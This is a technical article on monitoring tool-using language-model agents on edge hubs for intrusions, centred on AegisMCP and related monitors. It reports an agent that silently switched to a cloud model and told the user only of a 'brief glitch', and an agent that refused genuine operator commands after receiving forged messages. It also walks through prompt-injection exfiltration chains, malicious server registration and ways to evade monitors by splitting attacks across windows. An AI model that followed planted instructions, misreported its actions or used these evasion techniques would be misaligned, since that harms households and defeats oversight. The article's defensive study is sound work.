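# Detecting intrusions in tool-using language-model agents on edge devices

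## Tool-using agents on edge hardware and the intrusions they face

Intrusion detection for tool-using language-model agents means monitoring what an agent does and raising an alert when its actions look like an attack. A conventional intrusion detection system (IDS) checks network packets or operating-system activity for known attacks or departures from normal behaviour. Agent monitors instead check the requests that an agent sends to its tools. Many of these monitors must run on small machines such as home hubs, phones and network gateways, because agents now use those machines to unlock doors, read camera images and send messages.

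One such monitor is AegisMCP, which a team at Imperial College London built for smart homes. *AegisMCP* (Zhan, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2025) describes the monitor and a set of attacks for testing it.

### Agents, tool calls and MCP

A large language model (LLM) on its own only produces text. An LLM agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop and lets it use tools. The program gives the model the user's request and a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a specification of its inputs. The model then produces either a reply to the user or a structured request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting another tool. A tool call consists of the request, which gives the tool's name and arguments, and the tool's response.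 All the tool calls for one task make up a session.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, gives tools a common interface so that any compatible agent can list and call them. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, describes the protocol's three roles. The host is the application that contains the model, such as Claude Desktop. Inside the host, a client manages the connection to one server. The server is a process that offers tools and sends their names and descriptions to the client when it connects. The model chooses a tool based on its description, which is free text that the protocol does not check.

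Messages use JSON-RPC, a simple format for calling a named function in another program. In an example that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project gives with its July 2026 specification, the message has the method `tools/call`, the tool name `search` and the arguments `{"q":"otters"}`.

The same specification removed the connection handshake and the session identifier that a session-based monitor might have relied on. Google's *Scaling AI Agent Infrastructure with the MCP Stateless updates* explains that under the previous version, an HTTP connection began with a handshake, the server returned a session identifier, and the client repeated that identifier on every later call. An application that needs continuity now has to carry its own marker, for instance as a tool argument. AegisMCP groups events by session and predates the change, so anyone rebuilding it on the new protocol needs another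 way to tell which calls belong together. The old identifier was only a rough guide, because it marked a connection between one client and one server, and a single task can use several servers.

### Where the model runs and where the tools run

An edge device is a computer near the user or the sensors, with limited processing power and memory. The term "edge agent" can mean that the model, the tools, or both run on that device.

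*From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of voice-driven agents, describes systems that differ in how much they run on the device. DESAMO runs its audio model and its device control on one embedded board. ASTA does speech recognition and light language processing locally, and routes work between the device and the cloud as conditions change. CoFi-Agent keeps an audio model and its tools on the device but sends hard cases to a remote model.

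Home agents often pair a cloud model with a local hub. *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a group that overlaps with the AegisMCP team, describes a working example. The home system has one agent on a Mac mini, one on an Android phone and one on a small PC with an Intel N150 processor, which passes commands to lights, switches and a camera. Device traffic stays on a private network, but the agents use Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, so requests to those models go to cloud providers. The paper classes the system as "edge-local", though by its own definitions it is closer to a hybrid.

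For intrusion detection, where the tools run matters more than where the model runs. A call that unlocks the front door has to reach the hub even if the model runs in the cloud, so a monitor on the hub can observe it. That monitor cannot observe a call that the same cloud agent makes to an email service, for example.

In 2026, Home Assistant, a home-automation program that runs on a local hub, can act as an MCP server, which lets ChatGPT or Claude control the house. According to Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol*, Claude connects from the cloud even when the owner uses the desktop application, so the hub must be reachable from the internet. The default settings give the agent every set of tools on the hub, including one that can perform any action in Home Assistant, but they also require an administrator account. Read-only mode is off unless the owner turns it on.

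T3's *SwitchBot's new smart home hub will bring AI automation* reported that the SwitchBot AI Hub, a dedicated device, cost $259.99 and would support OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, by the end of February. According to SwitchBot, the hub runs automations locally, offers a camera-analysis service, and lets owners install Home Assistant on it. Running automations locally does not necessarily mean that the language model behind an OpenClaw agent also runs on the hub.

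Android Developers' *Overview of AppFunctions* describes an interface that lets phone apps offer functions to an agent, much as MCP servers offer tools, except that the functions run on the device. An agent needs a specific system permission to call them. As of May 2026, the connection to Google's Gemini assistant was in private preview.

### How planted text turns into permitted calls

One use that Android Developers suggests is asking an agent to find a noodle recipe in Lisa's email and add the ingredients to a shopping list. The agent searches the mailbox, reads the message into the same context as the user's request, and calls a function in the shopping app. If the email also contained an instruction to forward the last ten messages to some address, the model might treat it as part of its task.

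In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them instead of the user's request. The attacker does not need access to the agent or a flaw in its code. The instructions can be in a web page, a calendar entry, a document or the description of a tool. Shen and colleagues argue that the weakness exists because MCP does not enforce a boundary between instructions and data, and models cannot reliably tell the two apart.

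They also describe a real case from early 2025, in which attackers placed malicious files in public GitHub repositories. When a developer's assistant read one of these files through its repository tool, the text in the file led it to use a second tool to send out data from the developer's private repositories. Sandboxing did not help because the assistant already had the access the theft required.

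An ordinary permission check would have passed both steps, because it tests whether an agent may use a given tool, and developers want their assistants to read repositories and write to them. The harm came from moving private data from the first tool to the second on a stranger's instruction. Other defences have a similar limitation. A guardrail, a filter that judges the text entering or leaving the model, often examines one prompt or reply at a time. A network monitor may detect a connection to a new address but has no record of the file the agent just read. Zhan and colleagues designed AegisMCP on the premise that a monitor has to examine the calls together.

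Tighter permissions would stop some attacks, but owners have good reason to leave some calls permitted, and a monitor is most useful for those. An agent in read-only mode cannot unlock a door, but it also cannot turn on a light, which is the kind of task people connect an agent to their home to do. Another option is to ask the owner to confirm each call. Home Assistant notes that Claude does this by default, unless the user chooses to always allow a tool. Confirmation only protects the home if someone reads every prompt carefully, and Shen and colleagues list consent fatigue among their threats.

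### The threat model

A threat model states what an attacker can do and what the defender takes for granted. In the one that Zhan and colleagues use for AegisMCP, the attacker supplies content. The content may reach the agent directly or through web pages, email and calendars. By this route the attacker can make the agent

- chain harmless-looking tools to gather data and send it out,
- ask for the installation of a new MCP server, where the home's policy allows that,
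- send data to addresses that the home has never contacted, and
- insert filler calls and pauses between the steps.

The attacker can also reword or translate the planted instructions to get past text filters. The attacker cannot alter the operating system, the device firmware or the collector, which is the component that records the agent's calls. The attacker also cannot gain extra privileges on the hub or inspect the detector's parameters. The monitor uses metadata such as tool names, times and destinations, and never reads the contents of the calls.

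These limits make the problem tractable, but a real installation has to enforce them. In the AegisMCP testbed, Home Assistant and the detector share one mini-PC. If an agent there holds administrator tools, someone has to make sure that none of them can stop the collector or edit its records. The paper assumes that the attacker cannot compromise the collector's integrity and suggests signed, append-only logs as a safeguard.

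The model also leaves out actions that bypass MCP, such as commands sent over MQTT, a lightweight protocol that many smart-home devices use to pass messages through a central broker. In their deployment study, Zhan and colleagues sent their own broker a command with no sender, a command with a forged sender, a replayed command and a message published straight to a safety channel, and it accepted all four. To send such messages, an attacker needs network access or a rogue program inside the system, which planted text alone doesn't provide. Still, a monitor that checks only MCP calls would miss them.

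AegisMCP defines an attack as successful if data leave for an address that is off the allow-list or unusual for the task, if a device acts against policy or context, or if a newly installed server then receives calls and traffic. The first condition might miss an attacker who exfiltrates data through a service the household already uses every day, such as a shared cloud drive.

### Three attack templates

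The AegisMCP test suite consists of three templates. Each one allows filler calls, random delays, changing destinations and reworded prompts.

**Chained exfiltration** steals data with tools that the agent already has. Its standard form is a sequence of four calls:

`read_config → summarize → log → http_post`

Suppose the owner asks the agent why a camera keeps dropping offline, and the agent reads a web page where an attacker has planted instructions. Following them, the agent calls `read_config`, which returns the home's configuration, perhaps including network details and access tokens. It calls `summarize` to condense the result, then `log` to write an entry that isn't needed for the theft but makes the session look like maintenance. Finally, it calls `http_post` to send the summary to the attacker's server.

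Each of these calls has a legitimate use, and so does the whole sequence. An agent backing up a configuration to the owner's server could make the same four calls in the same order. The two sessions would differ in the destination of the last call, the text passed between calls, and whether the owner had asked for any of it. A monitor that uses only metadata has access to the destination, sizes and timing, but not the text. The main dispute in this field is how well such a monitor can detect intrusions.

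**Registering a malicious server** gives the attacker a lasting foothold. The agent installs a new MCP server and calls one of its tools, which sends data to the server's own address. The call and the transfer can recur in the same session or in later ones. An install followed by traffic to an unfamiliar address is distinctive, and the repetition gives a monitor several chances to detect the intrusion.

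How easily the first step works depends on the host. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol Client* describes how the hub's own agent can use tools from an outside server. The owner must add the server and then explicitly allow the agent to use its tools, so planted text alone should not be enough. But the owner approves a server's tools as a set, and the hub checks for changes to the tool list every 30 minutes, so a server that behaved well at first could presumably add a harmful tool later without fresh approval. Shen and colleagues call a change of behaviour after the initial audit a "rug pull".

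**Unsafe device control** aims at a physical effect. In the scenarios, a door unlocks at night, a camera silently streams or takes pictures, or an alarm goes quiet during a break-in. Whether a call is unsafe can depend on its context, since the call that unlocks the door at 3 a.m. may be identical to the one that lets the owner in at 6 p.m. Order can matter too, as when the agent disables a siren and then opens a lock.

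There is less evidence on the third template than on the other two. Zhan and colleagues calculated their accuracy figures from labelled traffic into which they injected only chained exfiltration and malicious registration. They tested the device scenarios in trials on a physical bench, so AegisMCP's headline accuracy does not measure how often it detects a night-time unlock.

### Kinds of detection and how to score them

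Signature detection compares activity with descriptions of known attacks. In the running example, a signature might flag any session in which `http_post` contacts an address off the allow-list after `read_config` has run. Such a rule needs little computation and is easy to explain to the owner. It fails when the attacker reads the same data with a different tool or sends it to an allowed address.

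Anomaly detection flags departures from a model of normal behaviour. It can catch previously undescribed attacks, but it will also flag harmless new behaviour, such as the owner's first backup of the configuration to a new server, because it detects only whether behaviour is new, not whether it is malicious. Practical monitors tend to combine anomaly detection with other methods. AegisMCP, for example, uses both learned scores and fixed rules for high-risk patterns.

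Online detection means detecting an intrusion while the session is still running. Timing matters a great deal in short sessions. After `read_config → summarize`, theft looks almost the same as routine maintenance. After `http_post`, the evidence is much stronger, but the data have already left the house. An alert can then prompt the owner to change passwords, but it cannot prevent the loss. With a door lock, the time left to intervene is the time the lock takes to move, which Zhan and colleagues put at about half a second.

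Researchers compare monitors by running them on sessions already known to be attacked or attack-free. The counts in this table are invented and assume that one session in ten is attacked, as in the default mix of the AegisMCP tests.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked sessions | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Benign sessions | 18 | 882 | 900 |

Recall is the share of attacked sessions that the monitor flags, here 60/100 or 60%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign sessions that it flags, here 18/900 or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that were attacked, here 60/78 or about 77%.

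Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are. Suppose the monitor has the same recall and FPR, but only one session in 1,000 contains an attack. Out of 100,000 sessions, it flags 60 of the 100 attacked ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 benign ones. Precision drops to about 3%, so roughly 34 of every 35 alerts are false. Most homes are presumably closer to this case than to the table, so a 2% FPR is a bigger problem than it sounds.

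Recall and FPR both depend on the threshold, the score above which the monitor raises an alert. Two other measures summarise performance over all thresholds. AUROC is the chance that a random attacked session scores higher than a random benign one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing. Average precision (AP) summarises how many flagged sessions are real attacks as the threshold comes down. With sessions ranked by score,

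AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

where Rₙ and Pₙ are the recall and precision after the monitor has flagged the top *n* sessions. If no scores tie, this equals the average of the precision at each attacked session's place in the ranking.

If a monitor ranks five sessions, from highest score to lowest, as attack, benign, benign, attack, benign, the attack scores higher in four of the six attack-benign pairs, so AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. Precision is 1/1 at the first attack and 2/4 at the second, so AP, the mean of the two, is 0.75. If each benign session is replaced with ten that score about the same, AUROC stays at 0.67, but the second attack drops to 22nd place, where precision is 2/22, and AP falls to about 0.55. An AP from a test with 10% attacks is therefore likely to overstate how well a monitor will perform in a home where attacks are rare. AUROC averages over the full range of false-positive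 rates, most of which no household would tolerate, so a monitor can have a high AUROC but poor recall at the strict thresholds it has to use in a home.

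## Where the monitor collects its data

A monitor can collect data at several points between the model and the device that carries out an action. The choice of point limits which attacks the monitor can detect and determines how much of the household's private text it handles. The table shows the exfiltration example, `read_config → summarize → log → http_post`, at five of these points.

| Collection point | What it records of the theft | What it misses | If the model runs in the cloud |
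|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy on MCP messages | Four calls, with tool names, times and sizes | Actions that don't use MCP | Works for calls that reach the hub |
| Network metadata | One connection to a new address, and its size | The calls that led to it | Works for traffic on the home network |
| System calls | A program opening the configuration file, then a connection | The reason for either | Works for programs on the monitored machine |
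| Text of prompts and calls | The planted instruction, the configuration and the summary | What a tool does beyond its reply | Works where readable text passes through the home |
| Model internals | How strongly each part of the input influenced a call | What the tools did afterwards | Only the model's operator can use it |

### A proxy on MCP messages

A proxy is a program that relays messages between two sides and can keep a record of them. In AegisMCP, Zhan and colleagues put one between the agent and its MCP servers. For each tool call, the proxy writes an `invoke` event with an event number, the time, the session, the tool's name and server, the status and the length of the result. When the agent registers a new server, the proxy writes an `install` event. A separate monitor on the home network records the destination, port and size of outgoing connections as `net_out` events.

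With invented values, and leaving out the event numbers, the theft would produce a record like this:

```
02:14:07  invoke   s41  read_config  hub  ok  4,812 bytes
02:14:10  invoke   s41  summarize    hub  ok  1,090 bytes
02:14:11  invoke   s41  log          hub  ok     12 bytes
02:14:12  invoke   s41  http_post    hub  ok     38 bytes
02:14:12  net_out  s41  203.0.113.9  port 443  1,204 bytes
```

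For tools designed to send data, such as `http_post`, the proxy writes the `net_out` event itself. For other tools, AegisMCP matches a network connection to a tool call by time and session, which is presumably harder when several sessions run at once.

By default the proxy doesn't store message text, but it can keep hashes, which are short fingerprints of a text. Matching hashes would show that the agent had posted the configuration file unchanged, but a summary of the file would have a different hash. The proxy still has to parse every message to extract the tool name and result length, so the household's privacy depends on what the software keeps. AegisMCP also has an optional filter that scores prompts inside the proxy, using keyword rules and similarity to 40 example phrases. With the filter on, the monitor no longer uses only metadata. Even the metadata are sensitive, since a log of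 lock and light commands shows when people are at home.

The July 2026 version of MCP makes some of this easier to collect. According to the Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026), each HTTP request must carry the method and the tool name in its headers, and servers reject requests whose headers and body don't match. A proxy can then identify a `tools/call` to `search` without reading the body. The release also standardises the names of tracing fields, which a monitor can use to follow one task through several servers and which could replace the session identifier that the protocol dropped. However, those fields are in the body, so a proxy that reads only headers would miss them. They also help only if the agent's software fills them in.

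A proxy could also go in the host application. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) compares places to defend MCP systems and argues that the host is the last programmable control point before a tool runs. The host has the tool's specification, the model's proposed call and the state of the task. The paper also finds that existing defences focus on tools and leave the host and transport layers less protected. A household can't install a proxy in a host that runs on a cloud provider's servers, so for a cloud agent it has to put the proxy on the hub instead.

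### Commands that bypass the proxy

The proxy has no record of commands sent over MQTT, such as the forged and replayed ones that the broker in Imperial's testbed accepted. Zhan and colleagues trace that weakness to the message format, which lets senders fill in their own names and includes nothing to prove them.

When the agents cooperated, all 100 commands that the team audited had a sender, a time, an identifier, a message type and details of the action. The testbed also copies agents' messages to a mirror channel, which a person monitors through Telegram, but a rogue program can publish directly to an agent's inbox channel without its messages appearing in the mirror. A collector on the message broker therefore needs more than complete records, and the paper recommends signed messages, replay protection and access rules for each channel. The team did not build or test these protections.

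The forged messages also led the agent that coordinates the others to treat the whole channel as hostile, which the team hadn't planned. It refused genuine commands from its operator until a person confirmed them over Telegram. An attacker could use the same trick to lock owners out of their agents without compromising any of the agents.

### Network metadata

A monitor on the home's router or switch records which machine connected to which address, when, and how much data it sent. It needs no cooperation from the agent and does not read message text. It can often get the hostname too, because many encrypted connections send it unencrypted in the Server Name Indication (SNI) field. When that field is also encrypted, AegisMCP checks the address and port against a local allow-list instead.

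A network capture provides little evidence of tool misuse, but it can expose events that the agents' own records leave out. In one experiment, Zhan and colleagues sent the phone's agent a 109 KB dump of sensor readings, more than its model could take in. The agent framework switched to Anthropic's cloud service without notifying anyone. The pattern of MQTT messages stayed the same, and the agent reported only a "brief glitch", but the network capture contained ten lookups of `api.anthropic.com`, compared with none in the baseline run.

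The paper describes this experiment inconsistently, listing a cloud model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, for the phone but calling the model that failed local. The result is therefore good evidence that an agent can change its model provider without leaving a trace in the application's messages, but weaker evidence that data had stayed in the home before the switch. Where agents use cloud models every day, a monitor would also need a list of which provider each agent is supposed to contact.

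### System calls and eBPF

An ordinary program must make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or connect to the network. Monitoring these calls covers what a tool does after it receives a request. If a tool runs a shell script, the MCP proxy records one `invoke` event however many programs the script starts, while a kernel monitor can record each program.

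On Linux, the usual way to do this with little delay is eBPF, short for extended Berkeley Packet Filter, which runs small programs inside the kernel. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, explain how it works:

1. A privileged user attaches a program to a hook, such as the point at which the kernel starts a new process.
2. Before loading the program, a verifier in the kernel checks properties such as whether its control flow is bounded and its memory accesses are valid. It rejects any program that it cannot clear.
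3. Each time the event occurs, the kernel runs the program, which can update tables in memory.
4. The program passes records through a buffer to ordinary software, which does the slower analysis.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines system calls with the text of the agent's conversation with its model. That conversation is encrypted on the network, so AgentSight attaches probes to the functions that encrypt and decrypt it on the agent's machine, and copies the readable text there. Other probes record new processes, opened files and network connections, and a filter in the kernel keeps only events from the agent and the programs it starts. To link the model's replies to system events, AgentSight checks whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event follows a reply within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether a filename, address or command from the reply appears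 in the system call. A second language model then checks the combined record for signs of an attack.

In AgentSight's test of prompt injection, a coding agent followed a link in a project's README file to a page with hidden instructions, then read the system's password file and sent it to a server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and a second model gave the session a high attack score. This single success doesn't establish a false-positive rate.

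AgentSight added 3.4% to the time the agent took to study a code repository, 4.9% (1.1 seconds) to writing code and 0.4% to compiling, an average of 2.9%. Zheng and colleagues ran each task only three times with AgentSight and three times without, using a cloud model whose response times probably varied. They ran the tests on a server and did not test an edge device.

Agent-Warden reads no prompts. It marks the agent's process and follows that mark through other processes and files, using four rules:

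- A process that a marked process starts is also marked.
- A file becomes marked when a marked process writes to it.
- A process becomes marked when it reads a marked file.
- When a marked process ends, its parent becomes marked.

The paper expresses these rules with Boolean matrices. For a single event that carries influence from *u* to *v*, the formula reduces to

τᵥ ← τᵥ ∨ τᵤ

where τ is 1 for a marked process or file and 0 for an unmarked one, and ∨ means "or". Marks spread, and no event removes them. This favours completeness over precision, because a parent gets a mark even if it never used its child's output. On a hub that runs for months, a large part of the system might end up marked.

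Cui and colleagues tested the rules on a script that an agent started. The script wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated program on the same machine later read it. Langfuse, a tool that records what an agent application reports about itself, had no record of the read. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 runs with each of its two ways of storing marks, on both an x86-64 and an ARM64 machine. Because the team designed the chain in advance, these runs test whether the mechanism works as intended, not how many real attacks it would catch.

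Agent-Warden is also one of the few agent monitors with measured overhead on ARM64, the processor family in phones and many small boards. On an eight-core Phytium edge machine, it added 3.5% to the running time of a workload that repeatedly created processes and read, wrote and renamed files. On a much faster AMD desktop processor, it added 0.2% to 1.1%. These figures are averages over 90 rounds, so they are steadier than AgentSight's, although the workload was synthetic.

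Agent-Warden's main gap in detecting exfiltration is that it doesn't track network connections. It could follow the stolen configuration through temporary files but would lose track of it at `http_post`. It also misses files that a program maps into memory, and its marks on files can disappear when the kernel runs short of memory or the machine restarts.

Both systems can monitor an agent that uses a cloud model, as long as the agent program runs on the monitored machine. When Claude controls Home Assistant from the cloud, the agent program runs outside the hub, so AgentSight can't copy its conversation with the model there and Agent-Warden has no agent process to mark. A kernel monitor on the hub could only follow the program that provides the tools.

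### The text of calls

A monitor can get the text of calls from the proxy, the host application or probes like AgentSight's. It can use this text to tell the theft from a legitimate backup that uses the same four calls, because the text shows whether the instruction to post the file came from the owner or from a web page.

The privacy risk is high. Calls in a home can contain emails, calendar entries, access tokens and descriptions of what a camera recorded, and a log of them would be valuable to a thief. Any gain in accuracy, which a later section examines, has to justify that risk. A monitor can lower the risk by analysing the text on the device and then discarding it, but a small hub may not have the computing power for a large model. AgentSight's second model needs the combined record as input, so a household that ran the model on a cloud service would send its private text to another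 company.

Reading text also exposes the monitor to instructions planted by an attacker. Such an instruction could reach AgentSight's second model and might lead it to classify the session as harmless. A monitor that records only tool names and sizes doesn't have this weakness.

### The model's attention weights

Some attacks use a malicious tool that the agent never calls. Suppose a malicious server offers a tool whose description tells the model to read the owner's SSH key, a login credential, before creating any directory. When the owner asks for a new directory, the agent calls a legitimate file-reading tool on the key. A proxy that scanned tool descriptions might catch the instruction, but AegisMCP's `invoke` events would show only a permitted read and no call to the malicious tool.

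Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MindGuard*, look for the cause inside the model. As a language model produces each token, which is a word or part of a word, it computes attention weights that set how much it draws on each earlier token. MindGuard groups the input tokens by source: the user's request, each tool's description and the results of earlier calls. It removes tokens that attract attention regardless of their meaning, then adds up the squared attention weights between each source and the new call to get an influence score, *w*. For every tool that the agent did not call, it computes

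α = w(other tool) / [w(user's request) + w(called tool)]

and raises an alert if α exceeds a threshold. In the example, the malicious tool's description would have a strong influence on a call to a different tool, so α would be high. Because the score belongs to one source, the alert also identifies the tool responsible.

Across seven model set-ups, average precision was between 94.4% and 99.4% when the benign calls came from sessions without poisoned descriptions. It fell to between 81.6% and 98.1% when they came from sessions where a poisoned description was present but had no effect. Even the first range is probably too favourable for a home, because average precision rises with the share of attacks, and in the Phi-4 test, for example, about 62% of the calls were poisoned.

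MindGuard needs the model's attention weights, which companies that sell access to a cloud model don't normally give to customers. Wang and colleagues intend it mainly for model providers, but also for organisations that run open models themselves. It adds little privacy risk in those settings, because whoever runs the model already has the text. They tested it on a server with an 80 GB A100 graphics processor, which is far more powerful than a home hub. The ratio also compares only tool descriptions, so it wouldn't flag an instruction in an email or web page that a tool returned. A later section describes monitors that use the model's internal activations to look for such instructions.

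### Why the collector must be trusted

A detector can't independently check its own records. If an attacker can delete the `http_post` event, the theft looks like a session that read and summarised a file. If the attacker stops the collector, the home appears inactive. AegisMCP's threat model assumes that the attacker can do neither. Zhan and colleagues suggest integrity checks on the proxy and capture programs in addition to signed logs. Signatures can expose later changes to a log, but they can't restore an event that the collector never received. Agent-Warden similarly assumes that the kernel and the privileged program that loads its probes are sound.

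Records can also go missing without any tampering. When Zhan and colleagues turned off the Wi-Fi on the phone in the Imperial testbed and forced the phone onto a USB connection, messages took 35.7 seconds to get through again, and until then the phone's agent couldn't receive commands or send its logs. Almost all of the delay came from the network, since reconnecting to the message broker took only about 9 milliseconds on average. The team considers 35.7 seconds an upper bound because the USB link is a developer feature, and a phone would normally switch to a mobile network faster. Even a shorter gap would let an attacker who can jam the Wi-Fi choose when the monitor loses contact, so a monitor should treat missing data as a warning.

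Special hardware could protect the collector from a compromised operating system. Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) can run software in virtual machines called realms, whose memory the main operating system can't read or change. A realm can also produce a signed statement of the software it started with, so others can check that software before sending the realm secrets. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent, its model and third-party applications in separate realms that communicate through protected shared memory.

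The isolation added at most 5.14% to query time compared with running the same parts as ordinary processes. Much of that overhead comes from using virtual machines at all, since AgenTEE was at most 2.52% slower than ordinary virtual machines. No CCA hardware was on sale at the time, so the team used a prototype of the architecture on a Radxa Rock 5B board, and the figures are only approximate. On this slow board, a typical chatbot query to a one-billion-parameter model took 278 seconds without the protection and 290 seconds with it.

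AgenTEE was designed to protect the companies that supply models and agents from each other and from the device's operating system. It doesn't stop prompt injection, because an agent in a realm can still follow instructions in an email. The team also didn't put a monitor in a realm. A realm should protect the monitor's memory and detection settings, but the main operating system would still schedule the processor and could stop running the monitor. If the agent is in a realm, monitors like AgentSight couldn't see inside it with their probes on the main operating system, so the owner would need the agent's supplier to allow a collector there.

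## Turning tool calls into graphs

A collector produces a list of events in time order. In the running example, the list shows that `http_post` ran after `read_config`, but not whether the posted data came from the configuration file. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a file deletion, which produces the same log entry whether it carries out the user's request or an instruction in a poisoned document. To tell such cases apart, a monitor needs information about how events relate to one another.

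A graph stores those relations as edges between nodes, which represent things such as tools or calls. The idea comes from host security. *Provenance-based Intrusion Detection* (2018) describes graphs that gain an edge whenever a program accesses a sensitive object in the kernel, and so preserve the history of what ran on the machine.

Zhao (2026), in *GRADE*, points out that edges for order take no extra work, because any record of an agent's run shows which step came next. Edges for data dependence are harder to get, because no record shows which earlier data a step relied on. A monitor has to observe that dependence (for instance, when two steps touch the same named file), get it from extra logging, or infer it from an assumption. Even an observed edge proves only that two steps touched the same thing, not that one used the other's data.

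AegisMCP builds its graph from metadata alone. *MCPShield* (Zavrak, 2026) uses the text of calls to add edges for data flow.

### The NEBULA schema

AegisMCP's graph format is called NEBULA. It has node types for agents, MCP servers, tools, devices, remote addresses, host machines, sessions and stored items such as files and credentials. It has six edge types:

| Edge | Connects | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
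| `invoke` | Agent → tool | The agent calls a tool |
| `install` | Agent → MCP server | The agent registers a server |
| `net_out` | Tool → remote address | A tool sends data out |
| `action` | Tool → device | A tool operates a device |
| `access` | Tool → stored item | A tool uses a file or credential |
| `perm` | Not specified | A privilege, or closeness to an install |

Each edge has a timestamp, with the other details the collector records, such as status and size, as attributes. The collector emits events only for the first three edge types, and the detector builds its features from those. A command to a lock would therefore appear only as a tool call, unless another component added an edge to the lock.

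Zhan and colleagues give every tool the same node type, `tool`, and store its provider (the server that supplies it) as an attribute. This lets the detector apply what it learned from old servers to a new one, whereas with a separate type for each provider's tools, every new server would introduce a type absent from training. They report that average precision dropped only modestly when they held out some combinations of provider and tool from training, but they give no figure.

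A tool from a malicious server has the same type as one from a trusted server, so only the attribute distinguishes them. The paper's example of a node label, `tool:http_post`, doesn't include the provider. If labels always omit the provider, two servers that both offer an `http_post` tool would share one node.

NEBULA is small compared with Agent-BOM, the graph that Li and colleagues propose. Agent-BOM has one layer for lasting components such as models, tools and memory, and another for the agent's goals, context, reasoning and decisions. It could represent the difference between a requested deletion and an induced one. But it needs records from inside the agent, which a home hub doesn't have when the agent runs in the cloud. The team tested it by reconstructing four attack scenarios, which tests auditing after the event and gives no false-positive rate.

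### Building a ten-second window

AegisMCP cuts the stream of events into fixed ten-second windows and builds a graph for each one:

1. Take the events whose timestamps fall inside the window. Events that arrive up to 2 seconds late still join it, and later ones go forward to another window.
2. Remove duplicates by checking each event's number against those already processed.
3. Group the events by session and calculate a summary of each session.
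4. Convert each event to a source node, an edge type, a target node and attributes.
5. Give each node a number that stays the same in later windows.
6. Save the graph in one file and the session summaries in another.

The allowance in step 1 covers short delays between the collector and the graph builder. It would not cover an interruption as long as the phone's 35.7-second loss of contact in Imperial's deployment study, so calls from that period would end up in a later window. Step 2 stops the same record from counting twice, for instance when someone reprocesses a log. It keeps a second call to the same tool, because that call has its own event number.

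Suppose a window opens at 02:14:05. It contains all five events of the theft, which produce five edges:

| Edge | Type | Time | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent → `read_config` | `invoke` | 02:14:07 | 4,812 bytes |
| agent → `summarize` | `invoke` | 02:14:10 | 1,090 bytes |
| agent → `log` | `invoke` | 02:14:11 | 12 bytes |
| agent → `http_post` | `invoke` | 02:14:12 | 38 bytes |
| `http_post` → 203.0.113.9 | `net_out` | 02:14:12 | 1,204 bytes |

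There are six nodes: the agent, four tools and the remote address. If the agent is node 0, the tools are nodes 1 to 4 and the address is node 5, the saved file stores the connections as two rows of numbers:

```
from:  0  0  0  0  4
to:    1  2  3  4  5
```

The file also lists the node types, edge types and times. It does not include the sizes or providers, so the detector has to get those from the event records.

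The graph is a star with the agent at its centre and one arm extending to the outside address. No edge runs from `read_config` to `summarize` or from `summarize` to `http_post`, and only the timestamps preserve the order of the calls. A legitimate backup with the same four calls would produce the same shape but end at a different node, the owner's server. The configuration file doesn't appear in either graph because the collector emits no `access` events.

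### Session summaries

The session summary restores some of the order that the star leaves out. Zhan and colleagues treat each session as a directed acyclic graph (DAG), in which arrows between steps never form a loop. They list the measures in the summary but don't give formulas, so these definitions are plausible readings of the names:

- Chain length is the number of calls in the longest run of connected steps, which is 4 for the theft.
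- Branching counts the places where one step leads to more than one next step.
- Closeness to an install is the number of steps, or the time, between an `install` event and a later call. The theft has no install, so it has no value here.
- Path rarity measures how seldom the same sequence occurs in past sessions. If 3 of 1,000 earlier sessions contained these four calls in this order, the share would be 0.3%.

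The summary also records the number of different tools (4), the number of network connections (1) and the duration (5 seconds).

Branching is the hardest of these to reproduce. According to the paper, the theft should have a chain of at least three steps and a short side branch, the `log` call that serves as camouflage. But the algorithm puts each session's events into a plain sequence, which has no branches. Placing `log` on a branch would require evidence that `http_post` used the output of `summarize` and not that of `log`, and the metadata don't include this. Depending on the rule for connecting calls, the theft is either a chain of four with no branches or a chain of three with one. Anyone rebuilding AegisMCP from the paper has to choose a rule, and the choice affects how unusual a session with filler calls appears.

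### When an attack spans two windows

The window above opened at a convenient moment. If windows open on each round ten seconds instead, a boundary falls at 02:14:10 and separates `read_config` from the other calls. AegisMCP calculates summaries separately for each window, so the values change:

| Measure | One window | First of two windows | Second of two windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | `read_config`, `summarize`, `log`, `http_post` | `read_config` | `summarize`, `log`, `http_post` |
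| Chain length, as a plain sequence | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Network connections | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Duration | 5 s | 0 s | 2 s |

The first window contains a routine read. The second shows the agent summarising something and sending it out, but doesn't show that the material came from the home's configuration. The detector may still raise an alert because the address is new, but neither window contains the link that made the sequence look like theft.

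Such splits are common. A session that lasts *d* seconds, where *d* is less than 10, crosses a boundary with probability *d*/10 if it starts at a random moment, so the five-second theft is split half the time. Sessions longer than ten seconds always cross a boundary, and many real sessions probably last that long because the agent runs its model before each call. An attacker can also force a split by pausing, which the threat model allows. The 2-second allowance doesn't prevent this, because it applies to records that arrive late, not to actions that happen later.

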